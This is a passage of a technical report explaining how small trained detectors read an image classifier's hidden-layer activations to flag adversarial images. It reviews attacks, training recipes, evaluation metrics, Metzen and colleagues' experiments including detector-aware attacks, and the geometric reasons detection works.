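# Detecting adversarial images from a classifier's hidden layers with small trained detectors

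## What is an adversarial image, and what must a detector do?

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that an image classifier gives it the wrong label. People usually don't notice the change. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy give the best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They shifted the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store, and Google's GoogLeNet classifier then labelled it a gibbon.

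Defenders can retrain the classifier to label adversarial images correctly, or they can leave it unchanged and add a separate detector that only predicts whether someone has tampered with an image. The detectors discussed here are small trained models that take as input the values computed in the classifier's hidden layers.

### From pixels to a label

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard research set of small colour images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. The classifier passes this list through a stack of layers. In the simplest design, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function. The layer's outputs are called its activations.

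The last hidden layer is the penultimate layer of the network. Its activations form a feature vector h(x), a condensed description of the image x; in ResNet-18, a common classifier, the vector has 512 entries. A final linear layer turns it into one score per class, z = Wh(x) + b. These scores are the logits. Softmax then converts them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The label is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit. The image affects the label only through the penultimate activations h(x), so an attack can't change the label without changing h(x), but it is harder to tell whether that change looks unusual.

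### How slight is "slightly"?

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual formal definition. If a classifier labels an image x correctly, an altered image x′ is adversarial when the classifier assigns it a different class, x′ lies within a distance ε of x, and its pixel values are valid. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) also requires that a human annotator's label stay the same. Experimenters seldom check this with people, though, and rely on the distance limit ε instead.

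This ε is the perturbation budget, and it means nothing until one names the norm that measures it. Two norms cover most of the work on detectors. With δ = x′ − x for the change, they are:

- L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)
- L∞ ("L-infinity"): ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

An L∞ budget limits how much each value in the image can change, but the attacker can change all of them. An L2 budget limits the total change, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread over the whole image. A common L∞ budget is 8/255, which lets each value change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) uses it as an example of a fixed budget.

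How much change a budget allows depends on the norm as well as the number. An attacker who changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 makes a change of L2 length (8/255) × √3072, or about 1.74. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested a detector with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 3.0. On CIFAR-10, the L2 attacker could therefore make a considerably larger change, so the two sets of results are not a like-for-like comparison.

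Neither norm matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Limits on these norms also don't describe the stickers and printed patches used in physical attacks, which are often plainly visible.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect of such small changes to simple addition. Suppose a unit in the network computes a weighted sum w·x over n inputs. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. With 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, the sum rises by about 96 times the average weight size, although each input moves by only about 3% of its range. This kind of weakness can appear without any fault in training. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves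 that in convolutional networks with random weights, a single gradient step of L2 length around ‖x‖/√d usually flips the output, where d is the number of inputs to the network. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, and it does not cover trained networks.

### The attacks, and where they stop

Most attacks use the gradient of the classifier's loss L with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction of change in the image that raises the loss fastest. A few attacks recur in papers on detectors.

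- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step: x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL). Every pixel value moves by the whole budget at once.
- BIM, the basic iterative method, repeats the FGSM step at a smaller size and clips the result back inside the budget each time. PGD, projected gradient descent, does the same from random starting points within the budget; Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the standard gradient attack.
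- DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, introduced, treats the classifier as locally linear and moves the image to the nearest class boundary, repeating until the label changes. It lengthens the total move by 2% so that the image lands on the far side.
- The Carlini–Wagner attack, or CW, minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that keeps falling until the wrong class leads all others by a margin the attacker chooses.
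- AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, runs four attacks at fixed settings: two self-adjusting versions of PGD, one attack that looks for small perturbations (FAB), and one that works by random search without gradients (Square Attack).

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test because defenders kept tuning their attacks badly and overstating robustness. They ran it on more than 50 published classifiers, and in all but two cases accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper reported.

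Cinà and colleagues divide attacks into those that minimize the change needed to alter the label and those that maximize the classifier's error within a fixed limit on the size of the change. This aim determines where the image ends up relative to the decision boundary, the surface where two classes tie for the highest logit. DeepFool stops just past the boundary, as does CW with its margin set to zero. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool's changes were about five times smaller on average than FGSM's, and about ten times smaller on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. BIM and PGD keep increasing the error after the label has changed, so they usually finish far past the boundary. FGSM takes one step of the full allowed size in a single estimated direction, so it may overshoot the boundary or fail to reach it.

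CW is hard to categorize because, with a large margin, it pushes the image deep into the wrong class. A CW result in a table of detector scores is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenters also report the margin. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) still relies on the older attacks FGSM, BIM, CW and DeepFool for its CIFAR tests.

### Accept or flag

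A detector computes a score for each image and flags the image if the score passes a threshold. Otherwise it accepts the image and keeps the classifier's label. The detector doesn't change the classifier's weights, so the classifier remains as accurate as before on clean images, meaning images that nobody has altered to mislead it.

Hardening a model against attacks tends to reduce its accuracy. Vashagh and Razavi-Far built a detector by retraining a full copy of the classifier on adversarial images, which makes it much larger than the detectors this report covers. On CIFAR-10, the copy labelled 85.7% of clean test images correctly, against 93.0% for the original. They used the copy only to check the original's answers, so every image that passed kept the label from the more accurate original.

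A flag does not supply the right label, so the system must decide how to respond. It can refuse to answer, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017), an early paper on detectors attached to hidden layers, considers semi-autonomous machines. In these machines, a flag could switch off autonomous operation and call a human, with a warning that someone might be manipulating the system. A false alarm would reject an honest user's image in the first case and waste a reviewer's time in the second.

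Detectors differ in the training data they need. A trained detector learns from labelled clean and adversarial images, so its builder must choose some attacks to train on. An anomaly detector needs only clean images and scores how unusual a new input is. For example, *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) fitted six anomaly detectors on clean images, then tested them against 16 families of attack.

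The distinction between supervised and unsupervised detectors is not always clear. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's activations lie from an average, scaled by how much the data vary in each direction. Computing it requires only clean images. But the best-known detector built on it also uses adversarial examples to set the weight of each layer, and the survey *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) lists it as supervised.

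### What the attacker knows

Papers often describe an attack as "white-box", meaning that the attacker has the classifier's weights and can compute its gradients. The phrase leaves open whether the attacker knows about the detector. Aldahdooh and colleagues therefore grade that knowledge separately:

- With zero knowledge, the attacker works against the classifier alone.
- With limited knowledge, the attacker knows what type of detector is in place and which features it reads, but has neither the detector itself nor its training data. The attacker can build a substitute and attack that.
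- With perfect knowledge, the attacker has the detector too and can optimise against it directly.

In a zero-knowledge, or detector-unaware, attack, the attacker doesn't know about the detector. In a detector-aware attack, the attacker uses limited or perfect knowledge of the detector to search for an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector scores as clean. Vashagh and Razavi-Far note that detectors that do well against zero-knowledge attacks often fail against detector-aware ones.

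The zero-knowledge assumption, that the attacker is unaware of the detector, seems a fair starting point for experiments but unsafe to rely on for security. *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) treats the unaware attacker as the typical case. Metzen and colleagues give a reason to think detectors are harder for attackers to study than classifiers: a system must usually show users its labels and can keep the detector's output internal. However, a system that refuses flagged images reveals the detector's output with each refusal, and a patient attacker can learn from that.

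### Hits and false alarms

The true positive rate is the share of adversarial images that the detector flags. Experimenters normally count only attacks that changed the classifier's label. The false positive rate is the share of clean images that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither rate alone is enough to judge a detector. Experimenters commonly choose a false positive rate first, then set the threshold that produces it on held-out clean images. Vashagh and Razavi-Far set their thresholds to flag 5% of such images, and the false positive rate on fresh test images from three datasets was between 5.1% and 5.6%.

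AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance over all possible thresholds. It equals the chance that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but it counts thresholds that nobody would use, such as one that flags half of all clean images. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector had an AUROC of 0.715 under a detector-aware CW attack. At a 5% false positive rate, however, it caught only 2.4% of the adversarial images, about half as many as flagging 5% of images at random would catch.

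Plain accuracy is an even worse measure of a detector, because experimenters often test on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, and real traffic will rarely be half adversarial. They commonly build such a test set by pairing each image with its altered version. On this set, a detector that catches 95% of attacks with 5% false positives is 95% accurate.

Suppose instead that 100 images in a million are adversarial (an invented figure, but not an extreme one). The detector catches 95 of the 100. It also flags 5% of the 999,900 clean images, producing 49,995 false alarms. Of the 50,090 alarms, 95 are real, or about one in 527. The detector's accuracy on this stream is still 95%, while a detector that never flagged anything would score 99.99%.

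If the false positive rate drops to 0.1% and the detector still gets the same 95 hits, false alarms fall to about 1,000, and roughly one alarm in 12 is real. A human reviewer could work with that. But keeping all 95 hits is a generous assumption, because a stricter threshold normally loses some of them.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one clean image in 10,500. A detector that good would raise about one false alarm on the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set, too few to tell it apart from a detector several times worse.

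## How is a small detector attached to a hidden layer and trained?

Training a detector requires a trained classifier, labelled images and at least one attack. The classifier computes its penultimate-layer activations h(x) whenever it labels an image, so a detector that takes them as input adds very little computation.

### The recipe

Published set-ups differ in the details, but the usual steps are these:

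1. Freeze the classifier, so that its weights can't change while the detector trains.
2. Collect clean images that the classifier labels correctly, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. Run an attack on each image.
4. Keep the altered images that the classifier now mislabels.
5. Pass the clean and adversarial images through the classifier and record the activations of the chosen layer.
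6. Label the clean activations 0 and the adversarial ones 1, with equal numbers of each.
7. Train the detector to predict that label from the activations by minimising binary cross-entropy.
8. Set the threshold on clean validation images.

Gorbett and Blanchard (2020), in *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, prepared their data in a similar way. They left three pre-trained classifiers unchanged, attacked only images that the classifiers got right, and kept only the attacks that worked. Their detector had to flag more kinds of input than most, including corrupted images, images from unfamiliar classes and ordinary images that the classifiers got wrong.

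In step 7, the detector outputs a number q between 0 and 1 for each image. For N training examples with labels yᵢ, the binary cross-entropy is

BCE = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln qᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − qᵢ)]

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for each example. An adversarial image (y = 1) adds 0.105 to the sum if the detector outputs 0.9, and 2.303 if it outputs 0.1, so confident mistakes increase the loss far more than confident correct answers. A detector that outputs 0.5 for everything has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. If the training loss stays near that value, the detector has learned nothing useful.

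It is safer to treat q as a score and choose the threshold separately than to read q as the probability that an image is adversarial. At best, q matches that probability only when half the traffic is adversarial, as in the training set. At the earlier rate of 100 adversarial images in a million, a q of 0.9 would mean a probability of only about one in 1,100.

Step 8 sets the threshold using only clean images. With 1,000 clean validation images and a target false positive rate of 5%, the experimenter chooses a threshold that 50 of the images score above. With a target of 0.1%, the threshold would depend on a single image, so strict targets need many more clean images.

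### Which altered images go into the training set?

In *Measuring the Contribution of Multiple Model Representations in Detecting Adversarial Instances*, Steinberg and Munro (2021) attacked 9,195 CIFAR-10 images and labelled every result adversarial, even when the attack failed. This made little difference for BIM and CW, which almost always succeeded. FGSM succeeded on only 78.87% of the images, so the classifier still labelled about 1,940 of its adversarial examples correctly.

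*Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) argues for keeping failed attacks because a detector should catch attempted interference even when it doesn't work, and because they make the test harder. Gorbett and Blanchard didn't want to reject an image that the classifier could still label correctly. The right choice depends on how the detector is used. A system that only needs correct labels has no reason to reject a failed attack, but a security team may well want to know about it.

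The choice also changes the reported numbers. On CIFAR-10, the detector in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* was 88.9% accurate against AutoAttack on a balanced test set that included failed attacks. Its false positive rate was below 5%, so it must have flagged fewer than 83% of all altered images, but it flagged more than 95% of those that fooled the classifier.

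Experimenters also have to avoid giving the detector an accidental clue. Attack software works with fractional pixel values that an ordinary image file can't store. Steinberg and Munro rounded their altered images to the usual 256 levels before recording any activations. Otherwise, a detector might learn to recognise traces of the fractional values, which would vanish when the image was saved.

A detector trained only on untouched and attacked images might also learn to flag any disturbance, including random noise. *Unity is strength* (2021) therefore adds training copies with random Gaussian noise that the classifier still labels correctly. These count as non-adversarial, so the detector has to learn to distinguish attacks from noise. Adding noisy copies did not improve the accuracy of the transport-dynamics detector.

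Steinberg and Munro trained each detector on a single attack. *NeuroTrace* (2026) describes one detector trained on a mixture of attacks, with strong results when tested on each attack separately. But its CIFAR-10 attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the common limit of 8/255. Changes that large should be easier to detect, so the result is weak evidence that training on a mixture would work for subtler attacks.

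Finally, the images used to train the detector can come from the classifier's training set or from data it was not trained on. Steinberg and Munro used CIFAR-10 test images, which seems the better choice when there are enough of them. The classifier's weights are fitted to its training images, so those images may produce more regular activations than new photographs do. A detector trained only on those activations could raise more false alarms in use.

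### Keeping an image and its altered copy together

An image and its adversarial copy are almost identical, so they should go into the same data split. Steinberg and Munro grouped each pair before dividing their data 90/10 into training and test sets. The transport-dynamics experiments kept pairs together by splitting the clean images first and then attacking each part.

*Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) illustrates the danger with text. Its dataset contains responses from 16 language models to the same questions, and a judge model is trained to classify each response as harmful or not. If a random split puts one model's response in the training set and another's response to the same question in the test set, the judge can score well by memorizing the question. The experimenters therefore put all responses to a question in the same set.

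If a split puts versions of the same photograph in both the training and test sets, the detector's test score can be higher or lower than its score on new photographs would be. Suppose the training set contains an FGSM copy of a photograph of a dog and the test set contains a BIM copy. Both are labelled 1, for adversarial, so a detector that has memorised the dog classifies the test copy correctly without having to recognise the attack. If the training set contains the clean photograph instead, the detector has memorised the dog with the label 0 and is more likely to misclassify the BIM copy.

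Keeping the original and adversarial versions of each image together also helps during training. Each image then appears once with the label 0 and once with the label 1, so its subject doesn't indicate the label. The detector can lower its loss only by using the difference between the two versions.

### Choosing the detector model

Logistic regression is the simplest option. It gives each activation a weight, adds a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

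q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

A linear support vector machine (SVM) uses the same weighted sum w·h + b but chooses the weights differently. Training finds a flat boundary that separates the two groups with the widest possible margin, and penalises examples that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side. The hinge loss usually replaces the cross-entropy in step 7. The output is a signed score rather than a number between 0 and 1, but the threshold works the same way.

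Both linear models measure shifts along one fixed direction in activation space. If attacks on cats and attacks on lorries push the activations in opposite directions, the two shifts can cancel out and a linear detector may miss both.

An SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel can draw a curved boundary. It compares a new input with stored training examples, and nearby examples count most. *SafetyNet* (2017) uses one on simplified activations: it reduces each unit's output to one of two or four levels, which turns the layer into a code c. The score is

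f(c) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ exp(−‖c − cᵢ‖² / 2σ²) + b

where the cᵢ are stored codes, yᵢ their labels, αᵢ their learned weights, and σ sets how quickly a stored example's influence fades with distance. The designers chose a small σ partly to deprive an attacker of useful gradients.

A small neural network can also draw a curved boundary without storing examples. Steinberg and Munro used one hidden layer of 100 units on 512 penultimate activations, with the default settings of the scikit-learn library. Such a network has 51,401 parameters, under half a percent of the 11,173,962 in each of their classifiers. (Their activations came from classifiers that shared the attacked network's design but had different starting weights, so the detector never read the attacked network itself.)

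ResNet-50, a larger classifier, has 2,048 activations in its penultimate layer. A logistic regression detector on that layer has 2,048 weights and one constant. A detector with one hidden layer of 100 units has 2,048 × 100 weights and 100 constants in the hidden layer, plus 100 weights and one constant in the output layer.

| Model | Stored numbers for 2,048 activations | Share of ResNet-50's size |
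|---|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression or linear SVM | 2,049 | 0.008% |
| Neural network, 100 hidden units | 205,001 | 0.8% |
| RBF-kernel SVM with 1,000 stored examples | about 2.05 million | 8% |
| ResNet-50 itself | about 25.6 million | 100% |

The 1,000 stored examples are only an illustration. The number an RBF-kernel SVM stores depends on the training data, and with 10,000 the SVM would be almost as large as ResNet-50.

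A small detector can still overfit. Steinberg and Munro's network had 51,401 parameters but was trained on only about 16,500 examples. They repeated every experiment 100 times with new random splits, which shows how much the results vary but doesn't remove the risk of overfitting.

The best model differs between experiments. Gorbett and Blanchard found that linear SVMs generalised better than SVMs with other kernels on the penultimate activations plus the sorted class probabilities. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* compared logistic regression, an SVM and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and the random forest always performed best. But that paper's detectors used far fewer features, only two for each block of the classifier, or 100 for the 50-block ResNet-152. A flexible model is less likely to overfit with 100 inputs than with 2,048,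 which may explain the different results. Logistic regression is a sensible first model to try on penultimate activations, and the neural network's extra 202,952 parameters are justified only if it performs better on held-out images.

Whichever model the builder picks, the detector is specific to one classifier. *GraphRectify* (2026) points out that a new classifier can change both the number and the distribution of the detector's inputs. For example, a detector built for ResNet-18's 512 activations can't accept the 2,048 from ResNet-50.

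### A ready-made version

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source Python library, includes a detector of this kind. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* as a binary classifier trained on the activations of one chosen layer in another classifier. The label is 1 for adversarial inputs and 0 for clean ones.

The current documentation for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox lists the detector as BinaryActivationDetector, in the module *art.defences.detector.evasion*. The user supplies the classifier, an untrained detector network, and the number or name of the layer to read. The "fit" method then trains the detector on images and labels, by default for 20 passes through the data in batches of 128. The "detect" method returns the detector's raw outputs and a yes-or-no answer for each image.

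This automates steps 5 and 7. The user still has to make the adversarial images, keep the pairs together and choose the detector's design. "Detect" has no documented setting for the threshold, so anyone who wants a particular false positive rate has to apply their own threshold to the raw outputs.

### Metzen's detector

Metzen and colleagues presented the landmark early work on such detectors at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2017. Vashagh and Razavi-Far place these auxiliary networks, trained on intermediate features, at the start of the field's history.

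Metzen's group at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence mostly attached the detector well before the penultimate layer. Activations in the middle of an image classifier form a stack of grids, called feature maps, that preserve where in the picture something occurs. The detector was therefore a small convolutional network, which slides the same learned filters across the grids. It branched off the classifier and output the estimated probability that the image was adversarial.

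For CIFAR-10, Metzen and colleagues trained a 32-layer ResNet on 45,000 images and froze it at 91.3% test accuracy. They then attacked all 45,000 images and trained the detector with cross-entropy loss for 20 passes through the originals and the altered copies. They held back the remaining 5,000 training images to choose between versions. Unlike the recipe above, this one used images that the classifier had trained on and kept altered copies that failed to fool it.

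The attacks were FGSM and the L∞ and L2 versions of BIM and DeepFool. The L∞ budgets for FGSM and BIM ranged from 1 to 4 brightness steps out of 255. These changes are small by the field's standards, and people could not see them.

### How accuracy depended on the attack's strength

The detector was tested on all 10,000 test images and their 10,000 altered copies, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. It was more than 80% accurate against every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 30%, and more than 90% accurate against those that reduced it to below 10%. A larger budget generally fooled the classifier more often and made the altered images easier to detect.

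For a given drop in the classifier's accuracy, DeepFool was the hardest attack to detect, FGSM was the easiest, and BIM fell in between. The L2 versions were slightly harder to detect than the L∞ versions. DeepFool's result is expected because the attack stops just past the class boundary.

If the errors divided evenly between missed attacks and false alarms, a detector with 90% accuracy would flag one clean image in ten. Early tests also made the detector look better because they used weaker attacks. For a later retest with a stronger attack, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reports a true positive rate of 81% at a false positive rate of 28%.

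### Where to attach it

The best layer for attaching the detector depended on the attack. For FGSM and BIM, it was a middle layer, where the features were already somewhat abstract but the grids still had their full resolution. For DeepFool, a later layer worked best, so the main experiments used that layer for DeepFool and the middle one for all other attacks.

The published accuracies come from the better detector position for each type of attack. A defender doesn't know in advance which attack will come, so they can't choose the position to suit it, and a single detector in a fixed position might do worse on some attacks.

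### Transfer to other budgets and other attacks

Metzen and colleagues also tested each detector on perturbation sizes it had not been trained on. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on small perturbations worked reasonably well on larger ones, but detectors trained on large perturbations did badly on small ones. If only one training set can be used, it should therefore contain small perturbations, provided that the detector can learn from them.

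Transfer between attacks was just as lopsided. Detectors trained on the L∞ version of an attack also worked well on the L2 version, and vice versa. Detectors trained on BIM also worked on FGSM and did fairly well on DeepFool, but those trained on FGSM did poorly on BIM. Detectors trained on DeepFool did not transfer well to the other attacks, though this may be partly because they were attached to a different layer from the rest.

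*SafetyNet* reports its own tests of Metzen's detector and gives a harsher assessment. The published version concludes that the detector is easily fooled by attacks it wasn't trained on, and interprets Metzen's own results the same way.

### Larger photographs, and one detector that learned nothing

The second set of experiments used photographs from ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes and a pre-trained VGG16, an older and much larger classifier. Metzen and colleagues attached the detector after VGG16's fourth pooling layer (pooling shrinks the grids). The detector had five convolutional layers with 196 feature maps each, followed by a small output stage. It had about 2.3 million weights, more than ten times as many as the 100-unit network above but under 2% of VGG16's roughly 138 million. The researchers trained the detector for 500 passes through 10,000 images and their altered copies.

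Accuracy was 85% or higher for every attack and budget except one. The test set had only 500 clean images, so differences of two or three percentage points between attacks may be due to chance.

The exception was the detector trained on images from the L2 version of BIM at its smallest budget, 400 on the 0–255 scale. It never did better than chance. For VGG16's standard input of 224 × 224 pixels, this budget allows a typical change of about one brightness step per pixel value.

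A second detector, which Metzen's group had trained on the same attack with a budget of 1,200, classified the images from the 400 budget with 78% accuracy. The network could therefore represent a useful pattern that the first detector's training had failed to find. Metzen and colleagues suggest that training got stuck in a poor local optimum or on a plateau, where small changes to the weights bring no improvement. A score near chance thus doesn't prove that an attack is undetectable. A builder could try training on larger changes to the images first and then reducing them, although this experiment didn't test that.

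The ImageNet results for transfer between attacks are detailed enough to set out in full. Each number is the detector's accuracy.

| Trained on | Tested on FGSM | BIM, L∞ | BIM, L2 | DeepFool, L2 | DeepFool, L∞ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| BIM, L∞ | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| BIM, L2 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| DeepFool, L2 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
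| DeepFool, L∞ | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

On ImageNet, the detectors trained on DeepFool transferred best, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 result. All the ImageNet detectors sat at the same layer, and the experimenters capped DeepFool's changes at 6 brightness steps, so the two experiments differed in more than the dataset. The norm also mattered more than on CIFAR-10. A detector trained on BIM's L2 version was 90% accurate on that version but only 61% accurate on the L∞ version, although the two attacks use the same basic procedure.

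Metzen and colleagues tentatively suggest why such detectors work. If clean images lie close to a thin surface in the space of possible images, an attack may push an image slightly off that surface towards a nearby class boundary. A small detector could learn to recognise these shifts, but only if their direction is consistent from one image to the next. On this account, a detector trained on one attack transfers to another when both shift images in similar directions.

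### When the attack targets the detector too

All of these attacks were generated without taking the detector into account. In the last experiment, Metzen and colleagues gave the attacker full access to both the CIFAR-10 classifier and its detector, and limited the change to any pixel value to one brightness step (an L∞ limit). They counted only images that the classifier mislabelled, because an attacker can pass the detector simply by leaving an image unchanged.

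At some settings of the attack, the ordinary detector's accuracy fell to nearly 50%, while the classifier's accuracy was under 30%. The attacker had defeated both networks without needing a higher limit on the size of the changes to the image.

Metzen and colleagues then trained a detector on attacks of this kind. Ordinary training uses a fixed set of adversarial images made before the detector exists. The new procedure instead altered each image in every batch with a probability of one half, using an attack aimed at the detector in its current state. The detector therefore had to keep correcting its latest weaknesses. It could have kept forgetting old attacks as it learned new ones, but the group found that training became stable without careful tuning.

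The retrained detector stayed above 70% accuracy at every setting of the attack. That is better than chance, but a detector with 70% accuracy that erred equally often on attacks and clean images would still miss three in ten attacks and flag three in ten clean images. The test also used the same type of attack as the training, so it doesn't show how well the detector would work against a different type.

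## Why would hidden activations reveal a perturbation?

Metzen and colleagues detected changes of a few brightness steps, too small for people to notice. They could do this partly because a classifier enlarges such changes as it processes an image. But the enlargement helps a detector only if it leads to activations that clean images rarely produce.

### How a small change grows

An attack shifts a unit's weighted sum more than random noise of the same size does because its many small changes all push the sum in the same direction. In the earlier example from Goodfellow and colleagues, an attack on 3,072 inputs with a budget of 8/255 raised the sum by about 96 times the average weight size. With random signs, most of the shifts cancel out, and if the weights are all about equally large, the sum typically moves by only ε√n, or 1.7, times their size.

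Training a network on random noise therefore does little to protect it from an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier for handwritten digits mislabelled 89.4% of FGSM images. When they trained a network on images with random changes of the same size, it still mislabelled 86.2%.

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, followed the growth through Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. At each layer l they divided the change in the activations by the size of the clean activations:

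E(l) = ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

Here f gives the activations of layer l, and the bars mean the sum of absolute values. Across 30 images, the relative change caused by an attack grew through the network and by the end was much larger than the change caused by random noise.

The same group trained a denoising network to restore the original pixels. Its failure shows that the size of a change matters less than its direction. After denoising, clean images differed from the originals by 0.0150 in average pixel value, and Inception v3 labelled 75.3% of them correctly. For denoised adversarial images the difference was 0.0164, but Inception v3 labelled only 13.8% correctly. The denoiser had removed most of the attack, but the classifier's later layers amplified the remainder.

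Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) show this in feature maps from the middle of a ResNet-50 in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*. The maps are active mainly where there is relevant content when the image is clean, but also across irrelevant regions when it is adversarial. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this noise is easy to see but hard to measure. A detector on the penultimate layer can't use the noise's location, because ResNet-50 averages each map over the whole image before that layer.

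None of this yet explains detection, because a detector receives one image and has no original to compare it with. A large change in activations is also not suspicious in itself, since a real photograph of a gibbon produces very different activations from a photograph of a panda.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, give a reason to expect unusual activations. They first dispute that having many inputs is enough to make a classifier vulnerable. Extra pixels increase the attacker's contribution to the weighted sum, but they increase the image's own contribution equally. When Tanay and Griffin enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, a linear classifier was no easier to fool with changes that looked equally strong. This is a fair objection to the linear explanation of adversarial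 images, though an attack still has a large advantage over random noise.

In one account, natural images occupy only a thin region, or manifold, of the space of possible images. Training determines where the boundary between two classes crosses this manifold but barely constrains the boundary's angle outside it. The boundary can therefore tilt until it is nearly parallel to the manifold.

Tilting a classifier's boundary can have very little effect on its accuracy. In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, the variance of the data is a million times smaller in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° along the narrow direction changes the label of only 0.2% of images. By the same geometry, the distance from a typical image to the boundary shrinks to about a sixth. The shortest path across the boundary then runs mostly along the narrow direction, away from natural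 images.

Tanay and Griffin prove this for linear classifiers and link extreme tilting to overfitting. Deep networks have curved boundaries in pixel space, so the account is a plausible analogy for them. Metzen and colleagues used this account to explain why their detector worked.

The decision boundaries are flat in the penultimate layer because only a linear layer follows it. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 turns 512 activations into ten logits, and only the nine independent differences between logits affect the probabilities. That leaves at least 503 independent directions in which the activations can move without changing the probabilities. An attacker who targets only the classifier has no reason to keep the activations normal in those directions, so the attack may make them abnormal there as a side effect.

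### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the penultimate layer has just two activations, plotted on a horizontal and a vertical axis. The final layer uses only the horizontal activation, labelling an image as a cat when that activation is negative and as a dog when it is positive. Clean cats centre on (−3, 0) and clean dogs on (3, 0), and both classes have a standard deviation of 1 horizontally and 0.2 vertically.

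An attacker starts with a typical cat at (−3, 0). A minimal attack, which stops as soon as the label changes, lands at (0.1, 1). A strong attack keeps going and lands at (8, 1). The table compares three simple detectors on these two attacks and a third that lands at (3, 0). The false positive rates assume normal distributions and equal numbers of cats and dogs.

| | Flag if horizontal > 0 | Flag if horizontal > 6 | Flag if vertical > 0.5 |
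|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal attack, (0.1, 1) | caught | missed | caught |
| Strong attack, (8, 1) | caught | caught | caught |
| Attack landing at (3, 0) | caught | missed | missed |
| Clean images flagged | 50% | 0.07% | 0.6% |

No single threshold on the horizontal axis can catch both attacks at a tolerable false positive rate. A threshold at 0 flags practically every dog, and one high enough to avoid flagging dogs misses the minimal attack, which lies in the gap between the classes. A threshold on the vertical axis can catch both with few false positives, because both attacks moved the image five standard deviations in a direction in which clean images hardly vary. Logistic regression would easily find this direction from labelled examples.

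The attack that lands at (3, 0) has the same two activations as the average clean dog image, so a detector that uses only those activations can't flag one without flagging the other.

Some attacks may come close to this. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that leaving the region of natural images can't fully explain adversarial images, because Stutz and colleagues found in 2019 that some of them lie inside it. There is less reason to expect a vertical shift from an attack that stays inside that region.

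### Are adversarial activations always unusual?

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that adversarial images lie outside the region of natural images, and looked for them in the last hidden layer. They used kernel density estimation, which scores an image by how many clean training images have similar activations. If the classifier assigns image x to class t, and Xₜ is the set of training images in that class, the score is

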